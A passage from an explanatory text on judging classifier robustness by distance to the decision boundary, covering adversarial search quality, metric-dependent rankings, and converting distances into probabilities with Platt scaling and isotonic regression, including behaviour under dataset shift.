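Here ρ is the network's accuracy on unaltered images, and ε₀ is the change size at which the best searches together fool it on every image. A is the area up to ε₀ under the robust accuracy curve for the search being tested, and A* is the same area for the best distances. An optimality of 1 means the search matched the best distance on every image.

One search, APGD, had an optimality of 90.9% on CIFAR-10 when the researchers ran its original code, but about 26% when they ran the version in the software library ART. They measured distance as the sum of all the changes to the pixel values. Suppose a network classifies every unaltered image correctly, ε₀ is 1, and the best distances average 0.30. The original code would then report an average distance, capped at ε₀, of 1 − 0.909 × 0.70 = 0.36. ART's version would report 1 − 0.26 × 0.70 = 0.82, which would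 make the same network look more than twice as robust.

The cause was the number of random starts. APGD tries to fool the network with a change of a given size, so finding the smallest size that works requires running it repeatedly at different sizes. ART's version made five random starts at each size, while the original made one. The extra starts used up the queries before the search could try smaller sizes.

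On ImageNet, the original code reached only 36.2% optimality for Euclidean distance, compared with 95.9% for the version in another library, AdvLib, which uses a different loss by default. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that such differences can create a false sense of security, and advise checking an implementation before relying on it.

No single search was best on every image, so combining several gives shorter distances. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, built combinations that use 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. Each larger combination includes the smaller ones, so extra queries never lengthen the distances. They used these combinations to test 30 robust networks on 1,000 images each. They then took the longest distance that any network had for each image and assigned these distances to an imaginary best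 network. A network's score is the area under its robust accuracy curve as a percentage of the imaginary network's area. An image that the network misclassifies before any change is made counts as a distance of zero, so this score uses the true labels, unlike CERTIFAI's.

More queries usually left the ranking unchanged. In six of the eight combinations of dataset and metric, the networks came in the same order with all three budgets. But one pair of CIFAR-10 networks changed places when the metric was the number of altered pixels. With 4,000 queries their scores were 60.3 and 59.8, and with 12,000 they were 56.8 and 63.4. The smaller search had been less effective on the first network, with an optimality of 91.1% compared with 96.8% on the second, which made the first look better than it was. (The second network's score could rise because the imaginary best network's distances also became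 shorter.)

Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save queries when comparing a new network with an established one. If the new network's curve after 4,000 queries is already below the established network's curve after 12,000, one can reject the new network, because more queries would only lower its curve further. This is sensible for ranking networks on a fixed test, but it doesn't prove that the established network is more robust. The established network's curve is also an upper bound, and a better search might lower it below the other one. Proving greater robustness would require a certificate for the established network.

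Goodfellow's problem also remains. All the searches in the combinations use gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that such searches can't faithfully evaluate networks that mask their gradients. The researchers propose adding searches that don't need gradients.

### Restricting the counterfactuals

Allowing only plausible inputs or only training examples can lengthen the distance but never shorten it, just like the limits CERTIFAI's users can set.

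The refused applicant in the earlier example has an income of 5 units (£30,000) and one year in the job. The nearest point on the boundary is at a Euclidean distance of 2. If the comparison is limited to real past applicants, and the closest one the model approves earned £48,000 with one year in the job, the distance becomes 3. If the bank then deletes that record, the closest might be someone who earned £42,000 with four years in the job, at a distance of 3.6. The distance has risen by 80% from the original 2, although the model's decision hasn't changed.

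Such a restriction can be reasonable. A refused applicant has little use for advice that nobody could follow, and a bank may not care how its model treats applications it will never receive. In these cases the restricted distance is the right one to measure, but it can't be compared with an unrestricted distance or with one measured using different records.

### The metric can decide the ranking

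Even when distances are exact, which of two models looks more robust can depend on how the features are scaled. Suppose model A uses only income and model B uses only age. For a typical applicant, A's boundary is 2 units away in income and B's is 3 units away in age, so B looks more robust. If £6,000 of income is then counted as two units instead of one, neither model's predictions change, but A's boundary is now 4 units away and B's is still 3, so A looks more robust.

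This could happen without anyone deciding to change the scale. The MAD-weighted metric divides income differences by the median absolute deviation of income in the data, so if that deviation is £6,000 among one year's applicants and £3,000 among the next year's, the scale doubles.

Scionis and colleagues' results include reversals of this kind. The table gives the ranks of three CIFAR-10 networks among the 20 they tested, where 1 is the most robust. Each network was trained to be robust under one of the four metrics.

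| Metric used in training | Number of altered pixels | Sum of changes | Euclidean distance | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Sum of changes | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Number of altered pixels | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Each network ranks first under the metric used in its training and 13th or lower under at least one other, so calling one of them "the most robust" is incomplete without naming the metric. Which metric to use depends on the changes one expects. For example, a faulty camera sensor might ruin a few pixels completely, while faint noise changes all of them slightly.

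Even under a single metric, the ranking of models can depend on the size of the change to the input, as it did for models A and B in the discussion of averages. When Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 networks by robust accuracy at different Euclidean distances, 17 moved by at least five places.

### Crude distances can still rank predictions

Errors in measuring distance matter much less for finding a single model's mistakes. Yan and Weng (Weng is also the first author of the CLEVER papers) compared five ways of estimating distance on the same specially trained CIFAR-10 network. Two are binary searches. The faster one chooses a direction once, and the slower one, PGD, updates it as the image changes. FAB and DeepFool are established searches for small changes, and the linear estimate runs the network forwards only twice.

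| Method | AUROC | Correct but flagged when catching 95% of errors | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search with PGD | 0.965 | 13.5% | 9.0 |
| FAB | 0.963 | 14.3% | 17.7 |
| Binary search in one direction | 0.959 | 13.7% | 59.6 |
| DeepFool | 0.958 | 17.2% | 6.0 |
| Linear estimate | 0.957 | 16.2% | 824.7 |

The linear estimate is more than 130 times as fast as DeepFool, and its AUROC is only 0.001 lower. The five methods' AUROCs range from 0.957 to 0.965, a spread not much wider than the variation between runs for some of them. All five do better than softmax confidence on this network. Yan and Weng conclude that error detection is not very sensitive to how accurately one measures the distance.

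If a search overestimates every distance by 50%, the predictions stay in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change, but the model's measured average distance is 50% too high.

Suppose the true average distance is 2.0 for one model and 2.4 for another. If the search overestimates every distance by 50% on the first model and by 10% on the second, the measured averages are 3.0 and 2.64. The search still ranks each model's predictions correctly by distance, but it puts the two models in the wrong order. Giving the search more queries until the averages stop falling would help expose the error, unless one of the models has masked gradients, which might make the averages stop falling too soon.

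## Support vector machines: turning a distance into a probability of being correct

Even if we know an input's exact distance from the boundary, we don't know how often the model is right at that distance. A support vector machine (SVM), for example, sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of a score, f(x), which is proportional to the input's distance from the boundary but isn't a probability. Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, proposed using cases with known labels to fit a curve that converts each score into a probability, a method still in common use.

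Training an SVM means looking for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes, with a penalty for training points that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Training also sets the scale of the score f, so that f is 1 at one edge of the gap and −1 at the other. An input with a score of 2 is twice as far from the boundary as the edge of the gap, but we can't tell from the score alone how many inputs with that score belong to the other class.

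The distance is also not always the one a counterfactual search would measure. If the boundary is curved, the SVM draws a flat one in a transformed feature space, and f is proportional to distance there. A popular transformation, the Gaussian kernel, gives

f(x) = Σᵢ cᵢ · exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b

where the xᵢ are training examples and the cᵢ, γ and b are constants. Very far from all the training examples, every exponential is close to zero and the score settles at b. If b isn't zero, the applicant who typed an extra zero in the income box would be very far from the nearest counterfactual, but would have an unremarkable score.

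### Platt's curve

The curve is

P(y = 1 | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

where y = 1 stands for one of the two classes, say applicants who will repay. A sets how steeply the probability changes with the score, and is negative if applicants with higher scores repay more often. B moves the curve sideways, so that the probability is one half at f = −B/A instead of at the boundary.

Suppose A = −2 and B = 0.5. An applicant with a score of 1 then has an 82% chance of repaying, and one with a score of −1 has an 8% chance. If the bank approves everyone with a positive score, it has an 82% chance of being right about the first applicant and a 92% chance of being right about the second, although both are the same distance from the boundary. An applicant with a score of 0.1 has only a 43% chance of repaying, so approving them is probably a mistake. The bank would make fewer mistakes if it moved its threshold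 to 0.25, where the chance of repaying is 50%.

Platt chose this shape because, when he plotted the scores of each class, they looked more like exponentials than bell curves. If the density of one class's scores falls off as e^(−af) as f rises, and the other's as e^(bf) as f falls, Bayes' rule gives exactly this curve. Fitting a separate bell curve to each class, as some earlier work did, can make the estimated probability of repaying rise with the score and then fall, which can't happen with Platt's curve. Suppose the repayers' scores are centred at 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the defaulters' at −1 with a standard deviation of 2. With equal numbers of each, an applicant with a score of 1 has a 77% chance of repaying, but one with a score of 5 has only a 6% chance, because the defaulters' wider curve is higher at that score.

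To find A and B, one chooses the values that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising

−Σᵢ [tᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the curve's probability for case i, and tᵢ is a target just below 1 or just above 0. With N₊ cases in class 1 and N₋ in the other, the target is (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for class 1 and 1/(N₋ + 2) for the other. For 60 repayers and 40 defaulters, the targets are 0.984 and 0.024. If the scores separated the two classes perfectly, targets of exactly 1 and 0 would make the curve steeper without limit, pushing every applicant's probability towards 0 or 1.

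All the information about correctness comes from the labels. If the bank scrambled its records of who repaid and refitted the curve, the distances would stay the same, but A would come out close to zero and every applicant would get about the same probability. If the bank instead swapped "repaid" and "defaulted", A would change sign.

The labelled cases shouldn't be the ones that trained the SVM. Training pushes many of those cases to a score of exactly 1 or −1, which won't happen with new applicants. Platt suggests holding out 30% of the data from the SVM's training and fitting the curve to it. When data are scarce, one can split them into three parts, train on two and score the third, and repeat until every case has a score from an SVM that wasn't trained on it.

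Platt compared the method on three datasets with a related model that learns probabilities directly, and neither was consistently better. The SVM needs less computation because its score depends on only some of the training examples. Adding the curve often reduced the SVM's errors too, which is possible because B can move the threshold.

Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, later found a bug in Platt's published pseudocode, which used one case's target for every case when computing the quantity to be minimised. They also proved that the minimisation problem is convex, so a search can't get stuck at a second-best answer, and wrote a more stable program. In 110 fits to one dataset, a corrected version of Platt's program averaged 589 overflow errors per fit, and theirs had none. The popular SVM library LIBSVM adopted their version.

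### Isotonic regression

Platt's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can be badly wrong if the true relation has another shape. Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. It fits a step function, merging neighbouring cases wherever the observed accuracy falls as the score rises. Suppose four equal groups of predictions, ordered from smallest to largest distance, are right 60%, 80%, 70% and 90% of the time. Isotonic regression merges the second and third groups, giving probabilities of 60%, 75%, 75% and 90%.

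This freedom helps when there are plenty of labels. *Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) compared the two methods on five types of classifier, including an SVM, and found that isotonic regression had a 22% lower expected calibration error (ECE) on average. With few labels, though, isotonic regression can fit chance patterns in the sample. If the classifier happens to be right about the 20 cases farthest from the boundary, isotonic regression may assign a probability of 100% to every future case at least that far away.

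*Comparative Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Donor Kidney Discard* (2026) found signs of such overfitting. It reports calibration slopes, which are 1 when the spread of the probabilities is right and below 1 when they are too extreme. The models' slopes were between 0.79 and 1.00 after Platt scaling, and between 0.51 and 0.83 after isotonic regression. The paper attributes the lower slopes after isotonic regression to a small set of labelled cases.

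An SVM for detecting chronic kidney disease gave the opposite result. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), Platt scaling raised the SVM's ECE from 0.031 to 0.307, while isotonic regression lowered it to 0.015. The paper suggests that the probability of disease didn't rise steadily with the SVM's score. That seems unlikely, because the SVM's AUROC was 1.000, so practically every patient with the disease scored higher than every patient without it. Another possible explanation is that the Platt scaling curve was poorly fitted.

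### A thousand labelled cases

Platt's method can also directly estimate the chance that a prediction is correct, using the distance as the score and "correct" or "wrong" as the label. Suppose a bank sorts 1,000 labelled cases into four equal groups by distance. To keep the arithmetic simple, every case in a group is at the same distance.

| Distance | Cases | Errors | Accuracy | Platt's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
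| 0.5 | 250 | 60 | 76% | 76.4% |
| 1.5 | 250 | 25 | 90% | 89.5% |
| 2.5 | 250 | 10 | 96% | 95.7% |
| 3.5 | 250 | 5 | 98% | 98.3% |

There are 100 errors, so overall accuracy is 90%. The last column comes from fitting the curve with targets of exactly 0 and 1, which gives A = −0.97 and B = −0.69. Isotonic regression would return the accuracies in the fourth column, because they are already in order.

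To find the AUROC, we compare every error with all 900 correct predictions and count a tie as half. For each of the 60 errors in the nearest group, 710 correct predictions are farther away and 190 are tied, which gives 805 out of 900. An error in the other groups gets 597.5, 365 or 122.5, respectively. The total over all 100 errors is 67,500 out of a possible 90,000, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Doubling every distance would raise the average from 2 to 4 and double a robustness score based on it. This could happen if someone changed the units, or if the search always stopped at twice the true distance. The accuracies and the AUROC wouldn't change, because each group would still contain the same 250 cases with the same errors. If the bank fitted the curve again, A would be half as large and every case would get the same probability as before.

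But if the bank keeps the old curve, it will be far too confident. The old curve gives the farthest group, now at a distance of 7, an error rate of about one in 1,800, when the actual rate is still one in 50.

Suppose next that all five errors in the farthest group fell on 25 people from one subgroup, perhaps the self-employed, whose income the form records badly. Accuracy is 98% for the whole group, 100% for the other 225 people, and 80% for these 25. If the errors had fallen at random, the chance of all five landing on these 25 people would be about seven in a million. Platt's curve and isotonic regression would still give each of the 25 a 98% chance of a correct decision, because both methods use only the distance.

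### Checks to ask for

Someone who is offered a robustness score as evidence of reliability can ask for a table like the one above, made from labelled cases like those the model will face. If accuracy doesn't rise from the near groups to the far ones, distance doesn't predict correctness for that model. If it does rise, the table also shows what accuracy to expect at each distance, which can't be worked out from an average distance. Qin and colleagues made the same comparison with ten groups of images.

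The next thing to ask is whether distance does any better than the confidence the model already reports. For a neural network that is usually its softmax probability, which costs nothing extra to compute. Both scores should be tested on the same labelled cases, by AUROC or by how many correct predictions a reviewer must check to catch most of the errors. Yan and Weng found that distance did better on CIFAR-10 but worse on ImageNet, so a result from another dataset isn't enough. (For an SVM with a flat boundary, the size of the score gives the same ranking as Euclidean distance, so there is nothing to compare.)

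Someone should then read the errors far from the boundary one at a time, because a curve fitted to the distances does not distinguish between their causes. The example has only five such errors, and their causes could differ. A borrower may have lost a job after the loan was approved, which nothing on the form could have predicted. An income may have an extra zero, which a range check would catch. The recorded outcome might be wrong, or the boundary might be in the wrong place for a whole class of applicants.

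It is safer to compute the accuracy for each important subgroup at each distance from the start than to rely on spotting a shared subgroup when reading the errors. Virdee (2026), in *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared the calibration of isotonic regression and temperature scaling separately under four conditions within one dataset. Temperature scaling divides a model's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. (With two classes, this is Platt's curve with B fixed at zero.) Its calibration slopes were between 0.76 and 0.95, while those of isotonic regression were between 0.14 and 0.27. With a slope of 0.2 and no other error, a stated probability of 98% would really mean about 69%.

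All of this has to be done again when the data change, because the table describes only the cases that went into it.

### How many labelled cases are enough

Suppose the 300 cases farthest from the decision boundary in a random sample contain no errors. The true error rate beyond that distance could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of 300 correct predictions would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.00994. So we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most about 1%. For n cases without an error, this upper limit is approximately 3/n.

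When there are errors, the upper bound on the error rate is the rate that would give only a 5% chance of seeing as few errors as were observed, or fewer. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which Gogulapati used to choose thresholds in *ShiftGuard*.

| Labelled cases | Errors | Upper limit for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 250 | 5 | 4.2% |
| 25 | 0 | 11% |
| 25 | 5 | 38% |

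The third row is the farthest group in the example. Its measured accuracy is 98%, but its true accuracy could be as low as 95.8%. The fourth row shows that a small subgroup provides little evidence of reliability even when the classifier makes no errors on it. To show an error rate below 1% for the self-employed, a bank would need about 300 of them beyond the chosen distance, with no errors. With one error, it would need about 473.

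If a quarter of all cases lie in the farthest group, it takes about 1,200 labelled cases to get 300 there. If ten groups must all meet the 1% limit, and the ten limits are to hold together with 95% confidence, the usual correction requires 99.5% confidence for each. That takes about 530 cases without an error in every group, or 5,300 in all. Near the boundary, no number of cases would be enough to show that the model meets the limit, because it makes more mistakes there.

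The limits also assume that the labelled cases are a random sample of the cases the model will face, and that nobody chose the distance threshold using those same labels. If a bank tries many thresholds and reports the one with no errors, that result is partly luck, though the threshold may also be good.

### After the data change

Some changes in the data alter only one parameter of Platt's curve. Suppose the share of applicants who will repay rises from 50% to 80%, while the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Bayes' rule then multiplies everyone's odds of repaying by four. A stays the same and B falls by log 4, or 1.39, so an applicant whose old probability of repaying was 50% now has an 80% chance. A recession that makes people with good applications default can change A too, or give the relation between score and probability a different shape, and unlabelled applications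 aren't enough to tell which has happened.

The most extreme recent failure involves the kidney disease models. After isotonic regression, the SVM's ECE was 0.015 on data like its own. On a small sample of hospital records from another source, it was 0.755, which means that the stated probabilities were off by about 75 percentage points on average. The paper describes this as a stress test, not a formal validation. The SVM's AUROC on the new records was also only 0.483, about what guessing would give, and no increasing calibration curve could have fixed that.

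*Split the Labor* (2026), which forecasts events up to 90 days ahead, reports a milder failure. Isotonic regression fitted on an earlier period lowered a measure of ranking by 0.009 on a later one. Ties are a likelier cause of this small loss than the paper's explanation, which is a change in how common the events were. The fitted curve never decreases, so it keeps cases in order except where its flat steps create ties, however common the events become. A change in frequency would make the probabilities themselves wrong.

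Larger studies of image classifiers show that calibration tends to worsen as images become less familiar. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested six networks on ImageNet and on 97 altered or newly collected versions of it. On ordinary ImageNet images, temperature scaling cut the ECE of one newer network, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016, and isotonic regression did better still across the networks. Both methods also helped on slightly corrupted images. But at the two most severe levels of corruption, every method they tried left another newer network, EVA, worse calibrated than no correction did. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level and 0.034 at the fifth.

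The reason is that the newer networks were underconfident on familiar images. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time but reports a confidence of 80%, and calibration raises that confidence to 90%. On badly blurred pictures, accuracy might drop to 75% while the reported confidence drops by only two points. The uncorrected network then reports 78%, which is nearly right, and the corrected one reports about 88%. Calibration removed the underconfidence that would have offset most of this error. Calibration still helped two older networks, which had been overconfident, on both newly collected sets of photographs.

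Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic changes, such as a new hospital scanner or photographs from a different region. For single models, the most effective step was to add pictures of textures, unrelated to the task, to the labelled images used for calibration, about one for every ten. This improved calibration on the changed data with every calibration method they used, and plain temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a method designed for such changes. Adding textures presumably makes the calibration step assign lower confidence to predictions on unfamiliar images.

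Calibrating with textures made the models more cautious, but on several datasets it also left them noticeably worse calibrated on familiar images. A hospital that expects its scanner to stay the same might reasonably prefer the ordinary method. Averaging the predictions of three models also helped. Adding textures to the averaged models often did harm, and it was better to calibrate each model in the ordinary way before averaging.

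Labels from the new data help more directly. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, studied language models that grade other models' answers and state a probability that each answer is correct. They fitted calibration curves on one task, such as arithmetic, and applied them to another, such as programming. Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new task. Each test used only 24 answers per task, so the individual results are noisy, but the comparison covers many pairs of tasks. Temperature scaling fits only one number, which probably helps when there are so few labels.

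They also asked whether a change in accuracy could warn that the old curve had failed, and found it to be a weak warning sign. Suppose half of the answers get a probability of 25% and half get 75%, and both figures are right on the old task. On the new task, the answers given 25% could be right 75% of the time, and those given 75% only 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but every probability is now wrong by 50 points. The AUROC would reveal this reversal, but not a case where the answers keep their order and the probabilities are all too high.

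As with accuracy, the old labels and the new unlabelled answers aren't enough to correct the curve. Afrin and Shihab prove that two tasks can look identical without labels, yet any procedure has a calibration error of at least 25 points on one of them.

A bank can detect a large drop in accuracy without repeating the whole exercise. Suppose the classifier used to be right on 98% of the cases in the farthest group, and the bank obtains outcomes for 50 randomly chosen new cases at that distance. It decides in advance to investigate if it finds five or more errors. If accuracy is still 98%, it will find that many about 0.3% of the time. If accuracy has dropped to 80%, it will do so 98% of the time. But if accuracy has dropped only to 95%, it will do so 10% of the time, so detecting a small decline would take many more outcomes.
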